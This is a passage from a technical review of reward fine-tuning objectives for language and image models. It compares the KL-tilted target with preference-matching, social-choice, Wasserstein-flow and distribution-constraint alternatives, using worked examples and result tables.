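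Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm by replacing log(q/p) in the DPO loss with q/p + log(q/p) and clipping large values. They prove that the resulting model comes close to any model that the preference data cover well, if β is suitable and the network can represent the target. Comparable guarantees for DPO require data that cover every candidate model. But the best β depends on unknown quantities. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies the same penalty through rejection sampling, without changing the model.

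Heavy-tailed errors no longer prevent the target from existing, provided that the reward has finite variance, but utility can still fall back to the base model's level. The factor max(0, r − t) is the integral, over all thresholds s above t, of a function that equals 1 when r exceeds s and 0 otherwise. The target is therefore a mixture of filtered models, each of which is the base model conditioned on the reward exceeding one of these thresholds. As β shrinks, t rises. Under the assumptions of the conditioning theorem by Kwa and colleagues, the average utility of every filtered model in the mixture then approaches the base model's, and so does the target's.

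Zhang and colleagues tested a related family, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the usual chi-squared divergence. For an order α above 1, a limit on the divergence gives a target proportional to p(x) × max(0, r(x) − t)^(1/(α − 1)), unless the limit is loose enough for the target to contain only top-scoring outputs. The team made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitudes to the power 6, 8 or 10, which preserves their order, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them with GRPO. The score that a stronger reward model gave the outputs rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under orders 2 to 10.

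The experiments used the same penalty weight for every order, although the Rényi divergence between a given model and the base model never falls as the order rises. The higher-order runs therefore also had a stronger penalty, and part of their stability may come from staying closer to the base model.

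## Reward scale, disagreement between people and faults of the base model

A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly could still produce a bad target, because the target also depends on how much β exaggerates those choices and on the probabilities the base model assigns to different outputs.

### What β means for a preference score

A pass-or-fail reward has no natural unit, since only convention makes a correct answer worth 1 and not 10. A preference score does have one, because Bradley-Terry training ties the gap between two scores to the log-odds of a preference. If a share s of people prefer A to B, then

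p*(A) / p*(B) = ( p(A) / p(B) ) × ( s / (1 − s) )^(1/β)

When the base model produces A and B equally often, the target matches the split in people's preferences at β = 1 and exaggerates it at smaller β. The table shows A's share of the two under the target.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
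| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to the two right-hand columns.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that a small β recalibrates an imperfect reward model. This would justify β = 0.1 only if the model had learned reward gaps a tenth of their true size. Xiao, Li and colleagues also say that reward models typically overfit their training comparisons. If overfitting makes the gaps too large, the correction would be a β above 1.

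### Near-unanimous comparisons

If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite reward gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that B then has zero probability under the target for every value of β, so the KL penalty no longer affects the choice between them.

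Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. In practice, regularisation keeps a reward network's scores finite, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting makes the usual two-stage procedure more robust than DPO, which has no separate reward network. But the protection is weak at small β. A reward model that never predicts more than 99% agreement can still score two responses 4.6 apart, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by about 10^20.

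Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win rate, the average probability that people prefer an output to one drawn from a comparison distribution. The optimum is still a tilted distribution, but its reward lies between 0 and 1. If the comparison distribution contains A and B equally, the reward gap between them is 0.5 when everyone prefers A and 0.1 when 60% do. With β = 0.1 and a base model that gives A and B equal probability, A's share is 99.3% in the first case and 73% in the second.

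*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the IPO loss controls only the ratios between the outputs in each compared pair. With too few comparisons, many models minimise the loss, and some may be far from the base model.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the case where a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They propose preference matching as the goal instead, meaning that the model's probabilities should be

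q(x) = exp(r(x)) / sum over all outputs y of exp(r(y))

A model that satisfies this produces A and B in the same proportions as people choose them. The formula gives the distribution q that maximizes average reward plus entropy, where entropy is the average of −log q(x). Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty of this general form achieves preference matching for every reward, except those that differ only by terms that do not affect the optimum. The KL penalty achieves it only when β = 1 and the base model gives every output the same probability.

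A small β is one cause of collapse, but their main concern is a lopsided base model. If the base model prefers A to B by 99 to 1 and people are evenly divided, the target at β = 1 is still 99 to 1. They drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found the models' relative preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in response length cause this.

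This measurement probably overstates the problem. Two paraphrases of the same opinion can also differ enormously in probability, especially if one is longer. How well a model represents an opinion depends on the total probability of all the responses that express it.

The measurement does show why β = 1 is unattractive in practice. In the earlier pair of 500-token responses, one is about 70 billion times as likely as the other under the base model. At β = 1, a 60/40 preference among people changes that ratio by a factor of only 1.5. Lowering β gives people's judgements more influence, but it also turns small majorities into near certainties wherever the base model is evenly divided.

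Removing the base model from the objective can make the generated text worse. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B for pure preference matching, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The reward model failed to penalize some of the gibberish that a language model can produce. For Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48, though some responses still degenerated into repetition.

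They therefore use a conditional version, which applies preference matching only to responses to which the base model assigns a high enough probability and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this brought the trained model's pairwise preferences closer to the reward model's, reducing the average KL divergence between them from 2.23 to 1.57. But entropy, their measure of output diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response became more than twice as long. The experiment does not show that minority opinions appeared more often.

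Slocum and colleagues separate the two roles of β. The KL penalty is the sum of an entropy bonus and a penalty for outputs that are unlikely under the base model. Giving the entropy bonus its own weight α changes the optimum to

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(β/α) × exp( r(x)/α )

At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference keeps its odds of 1.5 to 1, while the base model's odds of 70 billion to 1 shrink to 12 to 1. However, raising p(x) to a small power also makes implausible text relatively more likely. In the experiments, quality fell when α was large, and values of α between β and 1 gave the best results.

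### Opinion shares as a goal

A good reply to the complaint about minorities is that how often a model gives an answer need not equal the share of people who prefer it. Xiao and colleagues themselves require preference matching only for prompts where the response depends on opinion and no single answer is correct.

If the raters are judging a matter of fact and each is right 60% of the time, a model that matches them is also right 60% of the time. The target at β = 0.1 is right 98.3% of the time, because it acts like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues accept this point. They used a public preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that researchers attribute much of this variation to random error.

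Even on questions of taste, matching the split in users' preferences can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. Suppose that 60% of users want A, 40% want B and each user receives one answer. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average.

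Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. An answer that states the split would help the chain more than an answer drawn at random from it.

Variety matters more when a user samples repeatedly. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. If a model samples solutions in those proportions, five attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one that uses coordinates. If the model exaggerates the split as the target does at β = 0.1, the chance is 8%. Variety also matters when millions of people read answers from one model, because an opinion that 40% of them hold could almost disappear from what they read.

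A 60/40 split in the preference data has the same effect on a reward model whether it comes from careless rating or from a real difference in values, so a single β for all prompts will be wrong for some of them.

### What one reward learns from people who differ

With more than two outputs, the reward may not favour the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward fitted to comparisons from a mixed population ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an output to a randomly chosen alternative. This is because each output's predicted average win rate equals its observed one at the best fit, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

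*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. If only red and blue are compared, blue wins 60/40, and with an even base model the target at β = 0.1 gives blue 98.3%. Adding green to the comparisons reverses the result, although everyone prefers red to green:

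| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Average win rate | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| Target at β = 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.01% |

Even β = 1 fails to reproduce the shares of first choices, because no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these comparisons exactly. The result also gives people a reason to answer strategically, a danger that Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three supporters of blue falsely ranked red last, blue would have the highest win rate.

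*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work on this problem. It describes Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, at the risk of blandness. Near-duplicates are a particular difficulty for language models, which can express one answer in many ways. In the colour example, adding a second shade of green would raise red's average win rate to 80% and leave blue's at 60%, even if nobody changed their opinion about red and blue.

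According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers instead reduce each comparison to its majority vote before training. This ranks blue first, because blue wins both of its comparisons. But it also makes every comparison look unanimous, so the reward gaps become infinite again.

When people disagree, majority preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) classes such cycles as preferences that no reward model can represent. If all three majorities are the same size, the fitted rewards are equal and the target is the base model. A reward model with limited capacity can fail even when people agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues in which a reward restricted to a linear function of a few features ranks one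 output above another, even though every person prefers the second.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80% who are better off and raises it by 10 units for each of the other 20%. This raises average utility by 1.2, but if the base model mentions the grant half the time, the target at β = 0.1 mentions it in only about one in a million responses.

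If the gain to low-income students were 2 units instead of 10, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4, yet the comparisons would be identical, so no method could distinguish the two cases from this data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking by Borda count agrees with average utility when the disagreement acts as independent noise with the same distribution for every output. They also warn that giving full weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, since it would favour the people with the most extreme ones.

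In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness setting. At a sharpness of 5, a user picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. At that sharpness, with one comparison per user, every method has a worst case in which it achieves only about 39% of the best possible average utility. For reward learning under a KL limit, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with the sharpness. These bounds are for populations chosen to be difficult, so typical losses may be much smaller.

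Siththaranjan and colleagues detect some of the disagreement by training a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. They test it on data that mixes ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Using the 1st percentile of the score distribution as the reward reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Tilting with this reward penalises responses that score badly on either standard, but also any answer that a minority strongly dislikes.

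### The base model's proportions

Where people are indifferent, p* keeps the base model's proportions. If the base model makes the doctor a man in 80% of its stories and raters do not care about the doctor's gender, p* does the same at every β. Xiao and colleagues point out that switching to another f-divergence, the family that includes forward KL and chi-squared, does not help.

Correcting the imbalance through the reward is difficult because the result is sensitive to β and to the share of raters who prefer stories in which the doctor is a woman. At β = 0.1, the target is balanced if 53.5% of raters prefer these stories, but women make up 94% of the doctors if 60% do. At β = 1, balance would require 80% of raters to prefer them.

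Factual errors survive in the same way when raters cannot detect them. Suppose the base model gives a wrong date in 70% of its answers and the right one in the rest. If raters cannot tell the difference, the target also gives the wrong date 70% of the time. If 55% of them find the wrong date more plausible, the target at β = 0.1 gives it 95% of the time.

The opposite view is that the base model is a sensible prior, as in the Bayesian reading of the tilt. The perplexity of 2,344 is evidence for this view. People's comparisons cover a tiny part of what a language model can write, so the base model has to cover the rest. Even conditional preference matching uses the base model to determine which responses are meaningful.

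*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) treats the loss of these proportions as the bias. In its example, a larger teacher model chooses between two actions at a ratio of 9 to 1, and the comparisons are evenly split. Training on the comparisons alone moves the smaller model toward 50/50, whereas training relative to a fixed reference model restores the reference model's ratio. Xiao and colleagues would consider 50/50 correct because it matches the preferences in the data.

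Which answer is better depends on why the ratio is 9 to 1. If the teacher has learned which action usually works, the ratio is worth keeping, as with the two explanations of a machine's failure. There is much less reason to keep a ratio that reflects whose writing dominated the training data, but p* keeps it anyway. The base model's proportions also reflect the habits of whoever wrote the example answers it learned from. Changing those examples can correct a known imbalance without requiring raters to prefer one kind of output over another.

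## Other targets and other ways to measure closeness

The tilted distribution is exponential because the penalty is a KL divergence. Many other penalties, known as f-divergences, also average some function f of the ratio q(x)/p(x) over the base model's outputs. As in the forward-KL case, r(x) − β f′(q(x)/p(x)) must have the same value Λ at the optimum for every output the model produces. Solving for the ratio gives

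q(x)/p(x) = g( (r(x) − Λ)/β )

where g is the inverse of f′. For KL, f(u) = u log u and g is an exponential. The chi-squared penalty makes g a straight line, and forward KL makes it a reciprocal. With all of them, an output's weight depends only on its reward, so outputs with equal rewards keep the base model's proportions. To change that, the objective has to compare distributions in some other way.

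### Moving outputs instead of reweighting them

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far samples of one must travel to become samples of the other. Its squared version is the smallest average squared distance over all ways of pairing the two sets of samples. Suppose training maximises

average reward − κ × squared Wasserstein distance(model, base model)

where κ is the price of movement. Choosing a model and a pairing together amounts to choosing a destination x for each base sample y. The objective is then the average over y of r(x) − κ|x − y|², and no destination constrains any other. The best choice for each sample is therefore

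T(y) = the point x that maximises r(x) − κ|x − y|²

Moitra and colleagues prove that applying T to the base model's samples gives an optimal distribution. Under KL, by contrast, raising one output's probability requires lowering that of others, because the total is fixed.

In their example, the base model is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7. The reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With κ = 0.15, the rule is T(y) = 1 + y/2, which moves every sample halfway to 2. The table compares this rule with the tilt at β = 1.

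| | Base model | Tilted distribution | Wasserstein target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the left component | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| Centre of the left component | −2 | −1.49 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of each component | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Average reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Outputs between −0.35 and 0.35 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 34% |

The two targets give similar rewards, but the tilt leaves few samples in the left component. The Wasserstein target keeps half the samples there, which addresses the objection that the tilt lets one kind of output crowd out another. However, it moves those samples to a place where the base model's density is a thirtieth of its peak. It also halves the spread within each component.

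Text has no obvious equivalent of moving halfway. A developer would first have to choose how to measure the distance between responses, and the target would depend on that choice.

### Which rewards become easy

With the Wasserstein penalty, the only difficulty is computing T. If the reward is concave, like a hill with one summit, then r(x) − κ|x − y|² also has a single maximum, which standard methods find quickly. Concave rewards include the rewards −c(w · x)², which make the KL tilt hard to sample from.

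The hardness proof for those rewards relied on PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The Wasserstein version does not solve this problem, because its outputs need not be strings of +1s and −1s. For example, the list 3, 1, 1 has no equal split, but for large c the rule moves the string (+1, −1, −1) to roughly (0.67, −1, −1), which earns almost the highest reward without representing a split. Restricting the moves to strings of +1s and −1s would make the problem hard again.

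Convex rewards, which curve upwards, can be hard to optimize under a Wasserstein limit. Moitra and colleagues show this with a base model that always outputs the origin and a quadratic reward that is highest at certain corners of a cube. Those corners encode the best solutions to MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The KL tilt is trivial for this base model because the tilted model can also only output the origin.

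If the reward depends on only a few linear features of the output, the Wasserstein problem is tractable whatever the reward's curvature, because it only requires a search over those features. The corresponding result for KL requires a convex reward. A neural reward model over a whole image is usually neither convex nor concave and does not depend on a few linear features, so none of these guarantees covers it.

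### Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps

*WTF?!*, whose title stands for Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps, adapts the idea to models that turn noise into images. A plain Wasserstein penalty on the outputs would give a correction to apply after the base model has finished, leaving developers with a two-stage generator. A plain distance between starting noise and outputs would ignore what the base model has learned. The method instead charges for departures from the base model's velocity b. Reaching an output y from starting noise x costs

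c(x, y) = the smallest possible ∫ ½|velocity − b|² dt over paths from x to y

An output that the base model would have produced from x anyway costs nothing. As before, each starting point can choose its destination separately, by maximising r(y)/β − c(x, y). The equivalent control problem is to maximise the average of

r(X_1)/β − ∫ ½|u|² dt, where dX = (b + u) dt

This is the noiseless control problem that Huang and colleagues use for steering at sampling time, but here training stores the solution in the network.

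The standard control problem leaves a noiseless model unchanged, because a change u in the drift adds ½|u|²/σ² per unit time to the path KL, and this goes to infinity as the noise level σ goes to zero. If the KL weight is βσ² instead, the σ² cancels and the penalty is β∫½|u|² dt. The method's objective is the limit of this rescaled problem as σ goes to zero.

The fixed starting noise is therefore part of the target's definition, so there is no starting-noise bias to remove. Developers can also train and deploy the same noiseless sampler, which avoids the conversion errors that affect other methods. This approach addresses the difficulty of reaching p* by choosing a target that suits the sampler better.

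Training relies on a flow map, a network that jumps from any time in the generation process to any later time in one evaluation. Each update has four steps:

1. Jump from random noise to a partly generated sample at time t, using a frozen copy of the current model.
2. Jump to a random later time τ, and from there to the finished image.
3. Estimate the value at time t as r(X_1)/β − ½(1 − t)|u_τ|², and differentiate it with respect to the sample at time t.
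4. Adjust the control at time t towards this gradient, while training the map to stay consistent with its own velocity.

Because τ is uniform between t and 1, the single squared control in step 3 is an unbiased estimate of the remaining integral. The reward must have a gradient, so it cannot be a pass-or-fail checker.

### Results and compute

*WTF?!* first compares the exact optima in one dimension. The base model is the standard bell curve, and the reward is a smooth bump of width 2.25 and height 1, centred K standard deviations away. With 1/β = 7 for both targets, the average rewards are:

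| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein-tilted flow | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

At a distance of K = 5, nearly all of the apparent advantage over the tilt comes from a smaller penalty, though the paper attributes the growing gap to the tilt's inability to move probability to new places. The two penalties use different units. Shifting this bell curve by a distance Δ gives a KL penalty of Δ²/2 but, as the Gaussian formulas of Huang and colleagues imply, a control cost of only Δ²/π. Setting 1/β to 11 for the tilt compensates for this difference and raises its average reward at K = 5 to 0.54.

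The image experiments used the preference model HPSv2 for training and the other two only for evaluation. They measured diversity as the average squared distance between images under DreamSim, a visual similarity measure trained on human judgements.

| | Steps | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Base model | 250 | 0.218 | 19.45 | −0.25 | 0.84 |
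| Adjoint Matching | 250 | 0.243 | 20.26 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Meta Flow Maps | 250 | 0.291 | 19.83 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Variational Flow Maps | 1 | 0.307 | 20.91 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 1 | 0.319 | 20.24 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 250 | 0.330 | 20.45 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| **Text-to-image** | | | | | |
| Base model | 4 | 0.255 | 21.06 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Base model | 50 | 0.274 | 21.58 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
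| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 4 | 0.401 | 22.97 | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 50 | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.42 | 0.22 |

In text-to-image generation, the method scores well on all three preference models, and four steps work about as well as fifty. On ImageNet, it scores highest only on the reward it was trained on. Variational Flow Maps, which train a one-step sampler, score higher on the other two rewards with the same diversity. Moving samples has not removed the trade-off between reward and diversity, since every fine-tuned model in the table is less diverse than its base model at the same number of steps.

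Each text-to-image method had a budget of about 48 GPU-hours. The Wasserstein method reached Adjoint Matching's peak HPSv2 score with 47 times less compute than Adjoint Matching needed, and Flow-GRPO's peak with 280 times less than Flow-GRPO needed. These figures exclude the compute used to produce the flow map that all three runs started from. A developer with an ordinary flow model would have to produce that map first. Much of the saving probably comes from the flow map and not from the target, because the Wasserstein method uses a few jumps in place of Adjoint Matching's 40-step rollout.

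### When moved samples become implausible

The tilted distribution never produces anything the base model could not, but a Wasserstein penalty doesn't guarantee this. With a pass-or-fail reward, the rule T moves a failing output to the nearest point that passes, provided that κ times the squared distance is less than 1. The moved outputs therefore lie on the edge of what the checker accepts. If the checker is a neural network, an output changed slightly to turn a fail into a pass also fits the description of an adversarial example.

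Suppose the base model produces a nonsensical output one time in a million, and its reward is too high. Under the tilt, the output's probability stays negligible until β is small. With the Wasserstein rule, the effect depends on the output's distance from ordinary outputs, not on how rare it is in the base model. The Wasserstein target is therefore more exposed than the tilt to reward errors close to good outputs, and less exposed to distant ones.

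Measuring closeness along the flow makes samples less likely to end up in the gaps between modes. In the two-component example, the base flow maps starting noise of 0 to an output of 0, in the middle of the gap, and starting noise of 0.1 to an output of about 1. A small push early in generation can therefore move a sample across the gap, so there is little reason to leave it in the middle. However, the shares of the two components would then no longer be fixed, so the method loses some of the balance that the plain Wasserstein rule preserved.

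Huang and colleagues describe a second safeguard. Suppose all realistic images lie on a smooth surface in the space of possible pixel values. The base flow always ends on that surface, so a small change to a partly generated sample can only move the finished image along it. Differentiating the reward through the flow map therefore discards any part of the gradient that points off the surface. The safeguard depends on this assumption, and the controlled flow may still drift off the surface over many updates.

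The large experiments in *WTF?!* use the reward's gradient at the finished image directly, without differentiating through the flow map, so the theorem about the method's optimum does not cover them. In a matched text-to-image comparison, this shortcut did better on every measure, raising HPSv2 from 0.377 to 0.395, ImageReward from 1.34 to 1.40 and diversity from 0.163 to 0.195. These results are reassuring about image quality as scored by preference models, but none of the measures tests how likely the images would be under the base model.

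Where people are indifferent, the reward is flat, so the Wasserstein rule leaves samples where they are. For example, if people are indifferent to a doctor's gender and the doctor is a man in 80% of the base model's stories, the proportion is also 80% under this target.

### Penalties on the output distribution

Another approach keeps the KL penalty and adds a second penalty R(q) that compares the model's finished outputs with the base model's. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, call their version Distributional Functional Rewards. Their starting point is that the usual penalty on velocities also punishes changes of route that leave the outputs unaffected. Training maximises

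average reward − ν R(q) − β KL(q || p)

If R is convex, the optimum satisfies

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( ( r(x) + ν b(x, q) )/β )

where b(x, q) is the rate at which R falls as the model produces x slightly more often. This is still an exponential tilt, but the bonus b depends on everything else the model produces. The formula therefore defines q only implicitly, and training recomputes the bonus from the current outputs.

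Their main choice of R is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average distances within and between two sets of samples. Its bonus is

b(x, q) = average distance from x to the model's outputs − average distance from x to the base model's outputs

The first term rewards an image for being unlike the model's other images, and the second pulls it towards what the base model would have produced. Training adds the bonus to each image's advantage, so the bonus needs no gradient from the reward.

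The three-output model shows what this does to the target. If the distance between any two different outputs is 1, the bonus is simply p(x) − q(x). At β = 0.1 and ν = 1, the optimum is:

| | A (rejected) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Tilted distribution | 0.005% | 60% | 40% |
| With the added penalty | 4% | 54% | 42% |

The penalty lowers the ratio of B to C from 1.5 to 1.3 even though they earn the same reward, which no f-divergence penalty would do. It also brings back some of the rejected output A, because losing A counts as drift from the base model.

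Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on top of RAM, a form of reward-weighted regression with a velocity penalty. They compared models when each reached a task reward of 0.96, which is fairer than comparing them after equal training. For each prompt, they measured drift as the Fréchet distance between 64 images from the trained model and 64 from the base model. This distance compares the means and covariances of image features.

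| | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | Text rendering: drift | Text rendering: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, at its best KL weight | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With the discrepancy penalty | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With a DreamSim diversity bonus | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The diversity bonus only pushes images apart, so it helps variety more than it limits drift. It also optimises a quantity closely related to the diversity measure in the table, so its lead on that measure is weaker evidence of greater variety. A third version penalises the Fréchet distance. The discrepancy penalty limited drift as well as the Fréchet penalty did, without a pretrained image encoder.

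The added penalties increase the time per step by 3% to 9%, and the models also need more steps to reach the same reward. Models trained with the penalties still reach a GenEval score of 0.95 between 36 and 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO, but this speed comes from RAM, which is 44 to 57 times faster than Flow-GRPO without the penalties.

The method partly answers the diversity objection. Its best version still lost a quarter of the base model's diversity on GenEval, compared with 42% for RAM. Its only protection against errors in the reward is that it reaches a given reward with less drift. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that pulling outputs towards the base distribution preserves the base model's biases as well as its variety.

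### Requiring an average

Correcting a known imbalance means setting a requirement for many outputs together, such as "half of these biographies should be about women", which no single biography can satisfy or violate. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) argue in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that methods which score samples one at a time fail to control such collective statistics.

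Their alternative is to find the distribution closest to the base model among those that meet the requirement. Let φ(x) be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and let m be the required share. The solution is

q*(x) = p(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z

with λ, which is not 1/β here, set so that the average of φ is exactly m. The proof takes one line. For any q that meets the requirement, the average of λφ is λm, so

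KL(q || p) = KL(q || q*) + λm − log Z

and the right side is smallest when q = q*. This is an exponential tilt once more, but the developer specifies the result, and the strength of the tilt follows from it.

Khalifa and colleagues found that when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, only about 7% of the biographies it generated were about women. Reaching 50% requires λ = log(0.93/0.07) = 2.6, which multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by 13. Requirements can also be absolute. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) gives the example of a model whose biographies are all about scientists, half of them women. Requiring scientists filters the base model, and requiring that half be women tilts what remains. Khalifa and colleagues ran four experiments that each fixed a profession and balanced gender, and they report that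 training moved both quantities towards their required values.

A developer can combine such a requirement with a reward, which makes the optimum proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β + λφ(x)). In the earlier story example at β = 0.1, a 60% preference for women doctors produced 94% women. If the developer requires a share of half, λ is −2.7 in this example, and the target stays at 50% whatever the raters prefer. This is the most direct answer to the objection that p* copies the base model's proportions among outputs that the reward doesn't distinguish.

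It corrects only what someone has thought to measure. Within each group, the base model's proportions stay the same. For example, if 40% of its biographies of women and 10% of those of men are about artists, raising the share of women from 7% to 50% also roughly doubles the share of artists, from 12% to 25%, even though no one specified that change. A model could also meet a 50% requirement averaged across all prompts by making every nurse a woman and every engineer a man. A developer who objects to that has to set the requirement separately for each prompt.

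The strength λ has no simple formula when several requirements interact. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) treats the problem as related to reward fine-tuning. It estimates the solution from the base model's samples, then trains the network towards it. If the network is flexible enough, the result should be close to q*. This works for an attribute that appears in 7% of outputs, since a thousand samples contain about 70 examples. It usually fails for an attribute that appears in one output out of 100,000, because a thousand samples will usually contain no examples to reweight.

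An imperfect classifier for φ does limited damage when λ is moderate. At λ = 2.6, a mislabelled biography's probability rises by at most a factor of 13 relative to that of a correctly labelled one. But if the developer adds the requirement to a reward with a small β, errors in that reward are as dangerous as before.
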